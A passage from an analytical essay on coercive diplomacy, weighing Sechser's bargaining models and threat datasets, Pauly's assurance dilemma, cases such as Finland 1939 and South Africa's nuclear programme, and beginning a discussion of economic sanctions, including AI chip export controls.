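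Sechser is doubtful because the comparison uses only 19 cases and he thinks she is too generous in counting three Cold War cases as successes. One is a supposed secret nuclear threat to China in 1953 that nobody has shown reached Chinese officials. Reclassifying the three lowers the Cold War success rate to 27%. He also asks why anyone would doubt that a country will use force if doing so takes little sacrifice. His answer is that the United States can bomb a country with little sacrifice but cannot occupy one that way. In 2011 President Obama ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi did not have to guess whether they would come.

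In the model, k is the cost of the force that would actually settle the dispute. An air strike could cost a government very little, while the long campaign needed to get its way would cost it a great deal. The government might then overestimate its position and demand too much, while the target correctly judges that it will not carry the threat through.

### When the target expects another demand

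The game described so far has only one crisis. Sechser also considers a game in which the coercer may later make a demand on a different issue. That possibility gives a weak target a reason to fight over a demand it would otherwise have accepted.

This example uses the previous numbers, with war lowering the coercer's payoff by 0.1. If the weak target accepts a large first demand that a tough target would have refused, the coercer learns that it is weak and will demand 0.8 next time. If the weak target fights, the coercer takes it for tough and demands only 0.6, so fighting once saves the target 0.2 in the next dispute. If that dispute counts for half as much as the present one, because it is in the future and may never happen, the saving is worth 0.1 today. The weak target will then refuse any first demand above 0.7, although it would have accepted 0.8 in a single crisis.

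A coercer that understands this lowers its large demand from 0.8 to 0.7. In Sechser's equations, the chance of failure is then the same as it would have been without a second round. The target's concern for its reputation reduces what the coercer can take, but it does not cause more wars as long as the coercer allows for it. If the coercer demands 0.8 anyway, both weak and tough targets will refuse.

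*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) examines why coercive threats often fail even though states usually threaten much weaker opponents. A target that gives in loses what was demanded and may also look like an easy victim in future. The coercer can make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, and then even a target that worries about its reputation will comply. Sechser argues that militarily strong states are more likely to underestimate how much the target's reputation would suffer, and so to offer too little compensation. He thinks fear of what the coercer will do next "can motivate rational targets to fight losing wars to deter future aggression".

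The two-round game suggests one reason why this mistake could be worse for strong states. A coercer has to lower its demand to allow for reputation, by an amount that grows with the gap between the harm war would do to a weak target and to a tough one. A coercer that can do more damage widens that gap, so its demand will be too high by a larger amount if it ignores reputation.

The bargaining chapter and *Goliath's Curse* give different explanations of why strong states fail at coercion. In the chapter, the coercer knows that its demand is risky and thinks the risk worthwhile, whereas in *Goliath's Curse* it may not realise how much it is asking the target to give up. Advice to narrow the demand could help a government that has misjudged the target in this way, since it would prefer the smaller demand if it understood the target better. The advice is less likely to help a government that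 is gambling deliberately, because that government has already considered the smaller demand and rejected it.

Sechser uses the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939 to illustrate both arguments. Stalin was preparing for a German attack and wanted to protect Leningrad. He demanded a naval base at Hankö, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and islands in the Gulf of Finland, among other things. During months of talks, Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked the Finns whether they would perhaps give up this or that island. The Finns saw that the Soviets were testing how far they could push and refused to go along with it. Stalin moderated his demands several times but would not accept the Finnish counteroffers, and invaded on 30 November.

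Finland sued for peace after more than three months of fighting and gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Stalin had expected to defeat Finland easily, and Sechser thinks Stalin might have reconsidered his demands if he had foreseen these losses.

The case is hard for George's advice because Stalin's demands concerned the security of Leningrad, a vital Soviet interest on almost any definition. But meeting them could also have left Finland less able to resist a later demand. Sechser (2022), in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, notes that the invasion aimed to replace Finland's democratic government with a puppet Communist regime. Stalin's aims once he had chosen war don't show whether he would have left Finland alone if it had complied, but they make Finnish suspicion look reasonable. Sechser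 sees a parallel with Ukraine in 2022, where Russia again invaded a smaller neighbour after threats had failed.

The Finnish case doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts of failure. Stalin underestimated the Finnish army, so he would have asked for too much even if Finland had cared nothing for its reputation.

### Do targets resist because they expect more demands?

If targets resist partly to protect their reputations, they should give in more readily to a coercer that will have few chances to threaten them again. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this on more than 200 threats and found that coercers less able to make future challenges succeeded more often. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, summarises the results as showing that targets are more likely to resist a coercer that is nearby,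 has been aggressive towards them before, or can project military power.

This evidence is useful because some of these features should also make a threat more believable. A powerful neighbour can easily carry out its threats, so on a simple view its targets should give in more often.

The explanation for this pattern is less certain, since Sechser acknowledges that his data cannot directly show that fear of future demands is responsible. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, raises more specific problems with an earlier version of the test in Sechser's doctoral thesis. That version counted a threat as a success only if the target complied fully and fewer than 100 people died. A strong or nearby state can more easily kill 100 people while taking what it wants, so its threats may count as failures for reasons unrelated to the target's reputation. States that make many threats may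 also choose them less carefully. Dafoe claims only that the data do not rule out these problems as an explanation for the results.

Cebul and colleagues accept that fear of future demands probably matters, but they doubt that the target is trying to build a reputation. They suggest that the target may expect the coercer to make intolerable demands later, whatever the target does now. If so, it gains nothing by giving in and might as well keep what it has for as long as it can.

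The difference affects how much a smaller demand helps. In Sechser's game, the coercer can make up for the damage to the target's reputation by asking for less, and the target complies even though it expects another demand. If Cebul and colleagues are right, a smaller first demand may achieve little, because the target expects to lose the rest later anyway.

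## What the record of military threats shows

In a bargaining model, smaller demands are more likely to succeed because the modeller assumes the target will respond that way. Testing the idea on real states requires a list of threats that includes the failures, and a measure of how much each demand required the target to give up. Political scientists have made good progress on the list, but their measures of demand size are still crude, which limits what anyone can conclude about narrow demands.

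### Counting threats and successes

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) describes a dataset of 210 threats. The dataset includes a case if one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation in some material way, and threatened military force if it refused. Troop movements can convey the threat, and the message need not come from a head of state. Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban Missile Crisis counts, because the Soviets clearly believed the president had approved it.

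Sechser leaves out threats made during a war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and demands that the target could satisfy by doing nothing. He excludes a 1996 dispute in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an island and telling each other to give up the claim, because each had already taken what it was demanding. He also excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border. The data therefore cover demands to stop or undo something already happening, and contain little evidence about demands to abandon a plan.

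Sechser codes a target as complying fully if it meets the main substance of the demands, and partially if it meets only some of them. He records separately what the coercer later took by force, so the Kuwait crisis appears as a failed threat followed by a military success. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41%) succeeded. He compares this rate with two estimates for threats meant to deter attacks on other states, 50% and 59%. He treats the comparison as tentative because states may use the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

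A threat can succeed on this definition even if the coercer used some force. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) use the same dataset but count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the coercer used no force. The success rate falls to just over 30%. In 1968, for example, the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms. Czechoslovakia complied after minor fighting, so the case counts as a success only under the first definition.

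People usually cite Robert Art and Patrick Cronin's 2003 collection of American cases for a success rate of about a third, but one can also read it as containing no complete success. Both readings are possible because a coercer often gets part of what it wanted, or gets it only for a while. The rate also depends on whether a long confrontation counts as one case or several.

*Coercive Diplomacy* (Jakobsen, 2007) lists 37 attempts at coercive diplomacy by Western states between 1990 and 2005, counting each round of a long dispute separately. It finds five lasting successes, only two of which, with Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2003, came without the use of force. In ten other rounds, the target complied but later reneged.

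| Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sechser's dataset | Full compliance, with or without force | 41% |
| The same dataset | Full compliance without force | just over 30% |
| Jakobsen's 37 attempts | Temporary or lasting compliance | 41% |
| The same 37 attempts | Lasting compliance | 14% |
| The same 37 attempts | Lasting compliance without force | 5% |

A government that wants a target to keep to a limit for many years should probably pay most attention to the lower figures, because a success in Sechser's data may have required only a single act, such as withdrawing troops from a town.

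### Does the kind of demand matter?

Sechser sorts demands by subject. Of the 210 cases, 123 involved territory, 99 a change of policy, 23 the removal or replacement of leaders, and 15 reparations. Some involved more than one. His article does not give a success rate for each kind of demand, so we cannot tell from it whether, for example, demands about territory fail more often than demands about policy.

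The subject of a demand doesn't reliably indicate how much the target would lose by complying. Demands about territory include surrendering a province and withdrawing soldiers from another country's province. Demands about policy include cutting an import tariff and admitting weapons inspectors. A demand to limit AI training would also count as a policy demand, whether the target thought it trivial or ruinous.

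Sechser and Fuhrmann classify demands over territory and leadership as high-stakes and all others as lower-stakes. Of the demands made by nuclear-armed coercers, 51% were high-stakes, compared with 72% for other coercers. Yet nuclear-armed coercers succeeded less often (20% of the time against 32%), the opposite of what we might expect if lower-stakes demands were much easier to win. This is only indirect evidence, since nuclear powers differ from other states in many ways. But some individual failures also suggest that lower-stakes demands are not much easier to win. In the 1980s South Africa, then a nuclear power, threatened several neighbours to make them stop supporting African National Congress rebels. The threats failed, even though Sechser and Fuhrmann think compliance would have mattered relatively little to the neighbours' own security.

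The evidence is better for the largest demands. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* examines 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. American leaders chose coercion in 23 of them and went straight to brute force in the rest. In 19 cases they tried threats before using any violence, and these threats failed 13 times. Haun's explanation is that the United States often demanded things that a weak state or its rulers could not give up and expect to survive, such as part of its homeland or control of its own government. Even a believable threat is unlikely to make a government agree to its own destruction while it can still resist.

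The Bosnian Serbs refused every peace plan between 1992 and 1995 that required them to hand over land. They agreed to give up their western territory only after losing it in battle, and did so to keep the rest.

Haun offers this as a better explanation than the idea that weak states resist because they fear later demands. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. A state that surrenders a fortified border may endanger its survival precisely because its neighbour can then demand more.

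Michael Allen and Benjamin Fordham used two large datasets of international disputes to study why weak states refuse powerful ones. According to PoliSciData's *Why Weak States Refuse Powerful Demands*, they found more resistance when the threat was less credible and when the dispute concerned sovereignty or territorial integrity. The second finding agrees with Haun's argument and comes from a much wider set of disputes. But Sechser and Fuhrmann report that roughly 85% of the crises in one of these datasets, and 90% of the disputes in the other, contain no coercive threat. The result therefore depends on how well Allen and Fordham identified the disputes in which a strong state actually made a demand.

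A study by Altman also suggests that land is hard to win by threats. The National Interest quotes his finding that since 1945, coercive threats have gained territory only twice, while states have seized it 82 times. We can't calculate a success rate from these counts without knowing how many threats states made. Threats may have gained territory so rarely partly because governments that want land have learned not to ask for it.

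Extreme demands sometimes succeed. Haun acknowledges that Germany coerced Czechoslovakia into giving up homeland territory, and that the Soviet Union did the same to the Baltic states. Sechser's list of successes includes the removal of the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961, after an American threat. In all three rounds of Jakobsen's Haiti case, the United States and its partners demanded that the military government step down and restore the elected president. The demand failed twice when the only pressure was economic, then succeeded in 1994 when the coercers added a credible military threat and offered the rulers a comfortable exile.

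So in Haiti it was enough to change the threat and the inducements while the demand stayed the same. Kosovo is better evidence that the demand matters. In the autumn of 1998 Western states demanded that Serbia end the violence there, withdraw some of its forces and accept observers, and Serbia complied for a time. Early in 1999 they demanded that it leave Kosovo altogether, accept a referendum on independence, and give NATO access to the whole of Serbia. Serbia refused. After eleven weeks of bombing it accepted terms that, as Jakobsen lists them, no longer included the referendum or NATO access to the whole of Serbia.

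George would have predicted that sequence, but the demand was not the only thing that changed. Jakobsen lists inducements and assurances in the rounds of 1998 and June 1999 but none in the round that failed. By June, the bombing had also made the consequences of refusing worse. In Somalia, the clans complied for a while with a demand to stop fighting and hide their weapons, then resisted a demand to disarm and hand over power. There too, the coercers had stopped offering inducements and assurances when they enlarged the demand.

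Together, these studies support the claim that demands threatening a government's survival or its homeland are unusually likely to fail. They provide much less evidence that a coercer gains by reducing a demand that is already moderate.

### How the choice of threats affects the results

Part of the difficulty is that governments do not make threats at random, as Levy saw in George's cases. They also choose what to demand. A selection effect occurs when the process that produces the recorded cases distorts the relationship researchers are trying to measure.

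Suppose a coercer has ten timid neighbours and ten stubborn ones. It demands a province from each timid neighbour and a village from each stubborn one, and six in each group give way. The stubborn neighbours might all have refused to give up a province, but a researcher comparing the results will conclude that the size of the demand makes no difference.

Sechser's bargaining model implies that coercers will behave like this, and his data weakly suggest that they do. Coercers that spent less than their targets on armed forces succeeded in 28 of 47 threats (60%), while those that spent more succeeded in 59 of 163 (36%). The more plausible explanation is that weak states make threats only when they have a good chance of winning, or ask for less when they make them, since weakness is presumably not an advantage in itself. The data cannot distinguish these two possibilities because they don't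 record the size of the demand.

None of these studies fully solves this problem, because that would require knowing what the coercer would have demanded from a less stubborn target. Jakobsen's division into rounds helps somewhat, since researchers can see a demand change while the target stays the same. But the reason for the change is still uncertain, and a coercer may lower its demand because it has just learned that the target is stubborn.

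Some targets also give way before anyone threatens them. If the most timid governments do what a powerful neighbour wants at the first sign of displeasure, the recorded threats will mainly involve harder targets. Sechser reduces a related problem by including threats that produced immediate compliance, which the standard datasets can miss because they look for military action or a heightened risk of war. To test whether nuclear powers might be getting their way without making threats, Sechser and Fuhrmann use a statistical model that estimates the chance of a threat being made together with its chance of success. Allowing for this possibility did not change their results significantly, but they tested the effect of nuclear weapons, and the same might not hold for the size of demands.

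A different distortion occurs when the coercer does not want the target to comply. Haun describes two reasons for making a demand that one expects to fail. It can fill the time while an army gets into position, and it can make a later war look justified. In February 1991, Saddam Hussein accepted a Soviet plan that gave him 21 days to leave Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush, who wanted to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard, gave him 48 hours instead. Iraq would have had to abandon its heavy weapons to leave that quickly, and Haun thinks Saddam feared that such a retreat would expose him to an uprising at home. In Haun's account, President George W. Bush was counting on Saddam to refuse in 2003.

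Cases like these make large demands look less effective than they are, because the coercer wanted to be refused and so made the demand large (or the deadline short). Sechser deliberately keeps insincere threats in his data. He argues that insincerity is often obvious only in retrospect, and that removing such cases would mean using information the target did not have. That seems the right choice for explaining how targets respond, but the data then include some failures that a coercer who wanted compliance might have avoided.

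Hindsight can also bias researchers' judgements of how large a demand was. If they know that the target fought, they may conclude that the demand threatened something vital. Sechser's categories mostly avoid this problem, because a coder can tell that a demand concerns territory without knowing how the crisis ended. Haun's partly avoid it, because anyone can recognise a demand for homeland territory or a new government in advance, but researchers usually judge only afterwards whether a concession would have set off a coup.

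Whether Syria's 1970 invasion of Jordan counts as a case of successful coercion depends on such judgements. Haun counts Syria's withdrawal as a success, partly because Syria could keep its air force out of the battle without endangering its own survival. In his review of Chamberlain's book on American threats, Sechser denies that the United States coerced Syria. He says the United States sent ships to discourage the Soviet Union from interfering, and that mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. If he is right, the case is not evidence that modest demands work.

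Few of the threats in Sechser's data were between major powers. The 210 cases contain 242 pairings of a coercer with a target, because several states sometimes jointly threaten the same target. Only 20 of these pairings, or 8%, had major powers on both sides. General success rates are therefore an unreliable guide to what would happen if one major power tried to impose a limit on another.

### The coercer's own stakes

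George also advised coercers to demand only what their own vital interests require. There is less evidence for this advice than for the claim that targets resist when their vital interests are in danger.

One reason is that the main data hardly measure how much each side cared about the dispute. Sechser's dataset has no variable for this. Sechser and Fuhrmann's distinction between high and lower stakes applies to the subject of the dispute, so both sides receive the same value. It cannot identify the kind of case George had in mind, in which something was vital to the coercer and minor to the target.

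Sechser and Fuhrmann discuss three cases of roughly this kind. North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, Cambodia seized the *Mayaguez* in 1975, and Iran held the staff of the American embassy in Tehran from 1979. American threats failed, even though Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that the United States cared considerably more about the captives than the targets did and that releasing them would have had few material consequences.

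These failures show that a threat can fail even when the demand is easy to meet and the coercer is strongly motivated. Sechser and Fuhrmann found them by looking through a list of failures, so they don't show that motivation is useless. The demands were also probably not easy to meet in every respect. Iran's revolutionary government could have lost a good deal of standing by visibly giving in to Washington. It freed the hostages in 1981, when the threat of force had dissipated, and Sechser does not count this as compliance.

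Researchers can also infer the coercer's motivation from what it does. Moving troops is expensive, so a state that moves them probably cares more than one that only talks. Threats in Sechser's data succeeded half the time when the coercer mobilised or displayed its forces, and 12.5% of the time when it didn't. But mobilising also makes a state readier to fight, and targets may have been responding to that readiness. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of threats and mobilisations by American presidents since 1970 based on more than 124,000 archival documents, challenges the usual theory that costly signals make threats effective.

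Chamberlain's argument is also about the coercer's motivation. She argues that American threats now reveal little about it because the United States can fight with little sacrifice. She found a gap between success rates during and after the Cold War, but Sechser calculates that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. He also disputes her view that bombing Hanoi and Haiphong in 1972 coerced North Vietnam, because North Vietnam then signed almost the same agreement it had accepted three months earlier.

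The most direct evidence comes from very few cases. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser look for demands backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use nuclear weapons, which are much rarer than threats by states that have nuclear weapons. They find ten such demands since 1945 and judge that three succeeded. The plausible successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

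Downes and Glaser think the coercer's interests matter, but less simply than George suggested. Japan did not know the atomic bomb existed when it chose to fight, so learning of it could change Japan's calculations. But in most crises the target knows roughly what it faces and can back out early if it cares too little, so the states still in the dispute when one makes a nuclear threat are likely to be well matched in power and determination. Nobody can then predict the result from what was known at the start, although a coercer may still win by showing during the crisis that it cares more than the target had supposed.

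## Assurances that compliance will end the pressure

A target may refuse a demand even when it believes the threat and sees that it would lose very little by complying. It may expect the coercer to make further demands, or to punish it whether or not it complies.

### A small concession that weakens the target

A further demand is most dangerous when the first concession leaves the target less able to resist it. Suppose a government values its territory at 100, including 5 for a border strip that contains the country's fortifications. The country would win a war with probability 0.6 if it still held the fortifications and 0.3 if it didn't. The loser loses everything, and the fighting itself destroys 10 in value for the target whoever wins. As in the earlier examples, refusal means war.

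Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50, to the target. If the coercer would stop after getting the strip, the target should comply, because it would keep 95. But once the forts are gone, fighting would be worth only 0.3 × 95 − 10, or 18.5, and a coercer that knows this can demand everything above that amount. The target should refuse to give up the strip if it thinks a second demand is more than about 59% likely.

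The effect of a concession on the next dispute can matter much more than its value in this one. Shrinking the first demand from a strip worth 5 to one worth 1 would raise the cut-off only to about 62%. If the coercer asked instead for a strip worth 5 with no forts on it, the cut-off would rise to about 94%, because the target could still defend the rest.

Czechoslovakia surrendered its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938, and German troops entered Prague the following March. Japan had a different reason to expect further demands in 1941. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of political scientist Reid Pauly's 2025 book, follows an account of the negotiations by fellow political scientist Dale Copeland. In that account, Japan offered significant concessions on 28 August, and Roosevelt replied on 3 September with two new conditions. He added ten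 more in November, when Japan was again ready to make a deal. If Roosevelt wanted war, as Vasquez and Owsiak believe, no Japanese concession would have been enough.

### Punishment whatever the target does

The target may also fear that it will be punished even if it complies and no second demand follows. Let t be the chance of punishment if the target refuses, r the chance of punishment if it complies, and P the harm the punishment would do. Complying reduces the expected harm by (t − r) × P, and the target should comply only if this reduction is greater than what it would lose by meeting the demand.

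Suppose the probability of punishment is t = 0.8 if the target refuses and r = 0.1 if it complies, and punishment would mean a loss of P = 10. The target will accept a demand that involves a loss of up to 7. If the coercer makes punishment for refusal certain but raises r to 0.5 in doing so, the target will accept a loss of only up to 5, so the stronger threat obtains less. If r equals t, complying does not reduce the risk of punishment, and the target will refuse any demand that involves a loss.

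Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that many theories of coercion are wrong to take r to be close to zero. They do so because punishing a state that has already complied is expensive and seems to gain the coercer nothing. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a coercer's threat more credible tend to make its promise not to punish if the target complies less credible. He uses "assurance" only for that promise, and treats new demands on a weakened target as a separate problem.

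Pauly gives several reasons why a state might still be punished after complying. The coercer may be insincere, or may want to make an example of the target. In 1975 Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes on Cambodia even after the crew of the *Mayaguez* were free. The coercer may also have several grievances but only one punishment for all of them, so conceding on one does not end the punishment.

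Sometimes the coercer is sincere but cannot control its partners. In 1757 a French general agreed terms with the British garrison of Fort William Henry, and his Native allies, who had expected plunder as their only pay, attacked the retreating columns. A legislature can also undermine a president's assurances by keeping sanctions in place after a deal. Complying may also reveal something the coercer did not know, such as a secret weapons programme, and make it angrier or more ambitious.

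These problems suggest three remedies. A coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand and lift it when the target meets that demand. It can buy off, restrain or exclude the allies and legislators who might punish the target anyway. It can also disclose what it already knows, so that the target reveals less by confessing. Each remedy tends to conflict with building pressure. Recruiting more allies, or writing more grievances into a sanctions law, makes the punishment heavier but also adds people who can keep it from ending.

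### Power and restraint

Cebul and colleagues argue that power itself creates a version of this dilemma. A strong state is more likely to carry out its threat because it expects to win, but for the same reason it can more easily make another demand later. They think a strong state can compensate by building a reputation for restraint through a record of keeping its bargains and not pressing states that have complied. Bismarck did something like this when he declined to annex Austrian territory after defeating Austria. Mao Zedong, by contrast, saw no such restraint in the United States when its forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950. He decided that war was inevitable and dismissed later American promises.

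To test the theory, Cebul and colleagues surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

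Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and if it agreed. Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.45 points and lowered the credibility of the assurance by about 0.21. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.35 points, had no clear effect on the credibility of the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

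But Chinese superiority also made respondents less willing to resist, because the stronger threat outweighed the weaker assurance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power weakens assurances, but in this scenario power still helped the coercer on balance. The average effects are small compared with the differences between respondents, and members of the public answering a questionnaire may not judge a crisis as a threatened government does. Cebul and colleagues argue that officials think further ahead and so should care more about assurances, which is plausible but was not tested in the survey.

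### South Africa's bomb

From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors. South Africa was also under growing international pressure to end apartheid. Drawing on South African government records and officials' recollections, Pauly argues that the nuclear demands and the demand to end apartheid interfered with each other.

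In August 1977 the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The American ambassador threatened serious consequences, and American officials offered photographs of the site as proof. President Carter wrote on a memo that the South Africans could lie about what they had been planning, so long as there was no test. South Africa cancelled the test and promised not to develop a bomb.

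South Africa then developed a nuclear weapon in secret. Its embassy in Washington had reported that pressure was likely to grow whatever the country did. Andre Buys, who later chaired a group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa finished its first device by the end of 1979 and eventually built six bombs.

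By September 1985 sanctions were hurting South Africa's economy. A cabinet committee reviewed the nuclear programme and kept to its plan for seven weapons. The following year Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which put nuclear and anti-apartheid demands in a single law. An American envoy told the foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform.

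F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, gave way on both. He dismantled the bombs, began to end apartheid, and signed the NPT in July 1991. President Bush lifted the act's sanctions two days later. De Klerk did not admit until 1993 that the bombs had existed, partly because officials feared that inspectors would treat South Africa as they were treating Iraq.

A weak threat can hardly explain South Africa's refusals in the 1980s, since the punishment had already begun and the country's leaders knew it was serious. But they also had strong reasons to want a bomb, including Cuban troops in Angola. They had told their negotiators to drag out the inspection talks as long as possible, so South Africa's 1987 complaint that sanctions stood in the way of signing the NPT may have been partly an excuse. Pauly himself attributes the eventual disarmament mainly to the end of apartheid, because white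 leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government.

South Africa never received a firm offer to lift sanctions in return for nuclear concessions alone, which would have been the best test of his argument. In 1981 Reagan came close to setting aside the demand for political reform, but he relaxed the nuclear demand as well. Separating the issues would also have meant rewarding a government that kept apartheid, so members of Congress who cared more about apartheid than about the bomb had good reason to refuse.

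### Making the promise believable

A coercer can start by writing down which action will end which punishment. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986 did this for political reform, listing five conditions. When de Klerk visited Washington in September 1990, Bush told him he had to meet all five, and the sanctions stayed until he did. Such a list makes it embarrassing for the coercer to ask for more later, and it forces the coercer to decide in advance which grievances it will leave unpunished.

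A promise alone is sometimes enough to secure compliance. Pauly cites evidence from Russian archives that Khrushchev was ready to accept Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba even without a deal to remove American missiles from Turkey. But states can break written commitments. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a wider invasion in 2022. A coercer could also lift its nuclear sanctions and then reimpose them on human rights grounds.

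If the two sides exchange concessions in stages, neither has to risk everything by going first. But the coercer has to give some relief before it has all it wants, and the target may then stop complying. The coercer may also fail to do its part. After the 1991 war, Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained to inspectors that moving from 20% to 70% compliance would bring Iraq nothing. Staging also helps little if one step carries most of the danger, as when the target hands over its only forts.

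A third party can hold the payment or promise to protect the target, but then the coercer loses some control and the target has to trust someone else. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own money, which went to Qatar for safekeeping. Hamas then attacked Israel, and the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the money before Iran had used any of it. Qatar was a poor guarantor against the United States, which could put pressure on it. A very powerful coercer may struggle to find a guarantor it cannot influence.

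Domestic law can help if it makes relief automatic or lets sanctions expire unless legislators renew them, as *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recommends. But the government has to win votes for what its opponents will call a reward, and the target may simply wait for the expiry date. Legislators also can't bind their successors. In 2018 President Trump reimposed sanctions that his predecessor had waived under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Law can also weaken an assurance. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift some sanctions on Russia, which made the punishment look more durable and relief less likely.

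A coercer can reassure the target most convincingly by giving up the means of punishment, for instance by sending home an army that took months to assemble. This is also the riskiest step, because the coercer may have nothing left to use if the target cheats. In a few cases compliance itself removes the threat. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped to pay for their care. Once the EU was paying to house refugees in Turkey, Turkey had less reason to send them on.

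A lasting limit on weapons or computation rarely works like this. The coercer needs to be able to punish a violation years later, and the target has to live with the possibility that the coercer will misuse that ability.

The credibility of an assurance also depends on whether the punishment has already begun. A coercer that has threatened to bomb only has to refrain, whereas one that has imposed sanctions has to act to remove them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* concludes that sanctions relief should be harder to promise credibly. Restraint can still fail when forces are already on their way. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. The city was surrendering, but his order to stop the bombers reached the air base too late, and they arrived anyway.

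### Are the failures mostly failures of threats?

The usual explanation for failed coercion is that the target thought the coercer was bluffing or that it could bear the punishment. This fits some failures well, such as one cited by Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, in which Britain and France could not convince Hitler that they had the will or the ability to stop him from invading Poland. In Sechser's data, threats succeeded far more often when the coercer mobilised or displayed its forces. Pauly also admits that his theory fails in one of his cases, because Iran scaled back its weapons programme in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, without receiving any assurance.

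The formula allows for that case. When P is very large, even a modest difference between t and r may be worth a concession, so a frightened target will concede in return for a promise it doubts.

The usual explanation fits less well with a criminal case that Pauly describes. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The demand was small and exact, and the threat was credible because the attackers had already carried it out. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid. The attackers had done little to show that paying would restore the files, and it generally didn't. Many victims presumably had backups or nothing worth $300 on the machine, so the lack of assurance cannot explain every refusal, but a stronger threat would not have helped much.

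Pauly's evidence also has limits. He rates the credibility of each threat and assurance as low, medium or high, and knowing how each case ended could bias his ratings. He relies largely on what leaders said, but a leader who wants to keep a weapon has reason to tell his colleagues that giving it up would be pointless. Pauly also finds that American National Security Strategy documents contain about thirteen times as many threats as assurances, which suggests that officials neglect assurances but not that this neglect causes failures.

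Which problem matters more probably depends on what the target already believes. The median respondent in the survey by Cebul and colleagues thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more credible. They suggest that power would help less, and might even backfire, against a target that was already nearly certain of punishment. A weak state facing the United States will often be in that position. If an American president responds to its refusal by adding pressure, this may make the threat more credible when what the state doubts is that complying will end the pressure.

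## Economic sanctions as enforcement

A government that wants to add pressure without going to war usually turns to trade and finance. It can ban exports to the target, refuse its goods, freeze its bank accounts or cut off its aid. Researchers call the state or coalition that imposes sanctions the sender. Sanctions have a poor record of enforcing limits that have to last for decades, although they look better suited to it than bombing.

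### Punishment, denial and warning

A sanction can work as a punishment, reducing the target's income until it complies. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, think this is unlikely to succeed if the two sides do little business with each other, unless the demand is extremely modest. It also won't work if the target has an easy substitute or, as with any threat, doubts that complying will end the pressure. The loss must also reach someone who can change the policy. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, thinks it often doesn't. Nationalism makes people put up with more hardship than the sanctioning state expects, and even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents.

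A sanction can also deny the target something it needs to do the forbidden thing. Western states did this during the Cold War by restricting exports of strategic goods to the Soviet Union and its allies. Pape treats this kind of embargo separately from sanctions proper, because it can delay a weapon without changing anyone's mind. Such an embargo works only if the target cannot make the good itself and there are few enough suppliers that all of them can be persuaded to refuse. Controls on AI chips work mainly this way.

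Leaks weaken sanctions meant to deny a target goods more than sanctions meant to punish it. Suppose a target needs 10,000 machines for a forbidden project and could normally import 2,000 a month. An embargo that stops 90% of them still lets in 200 a month, so the target has its 10,000 machines after 50 months instead of five. If a tenth of ordinary trade got past a punitive sanction, the target would still suffer most of the loss every month. Denial only delays the project, and the value of the delay depends on how quickly the machines wear out or fall behind newer ones.

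Finally, a sanction can warn other states, provided they are vulnerable to the same treatment and expect to receive it. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a statistical study of sanctions imposed on one party to a military conflict, which found that the sanctions modestly deterred similar countries from starting new conflicts over the next five years. A sanction may therefore do some good even if its target remains defiant.

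These purposes conflict when the sender decides whether to lift a sanction. Punishment has to stop when the target complies, but denial has to continue as long as the target might misuse the goods. If the sender lifts a sanction because punishment has failed to make the target comply, other states may conclude that they could outlast the sender too.

### Counting the successes

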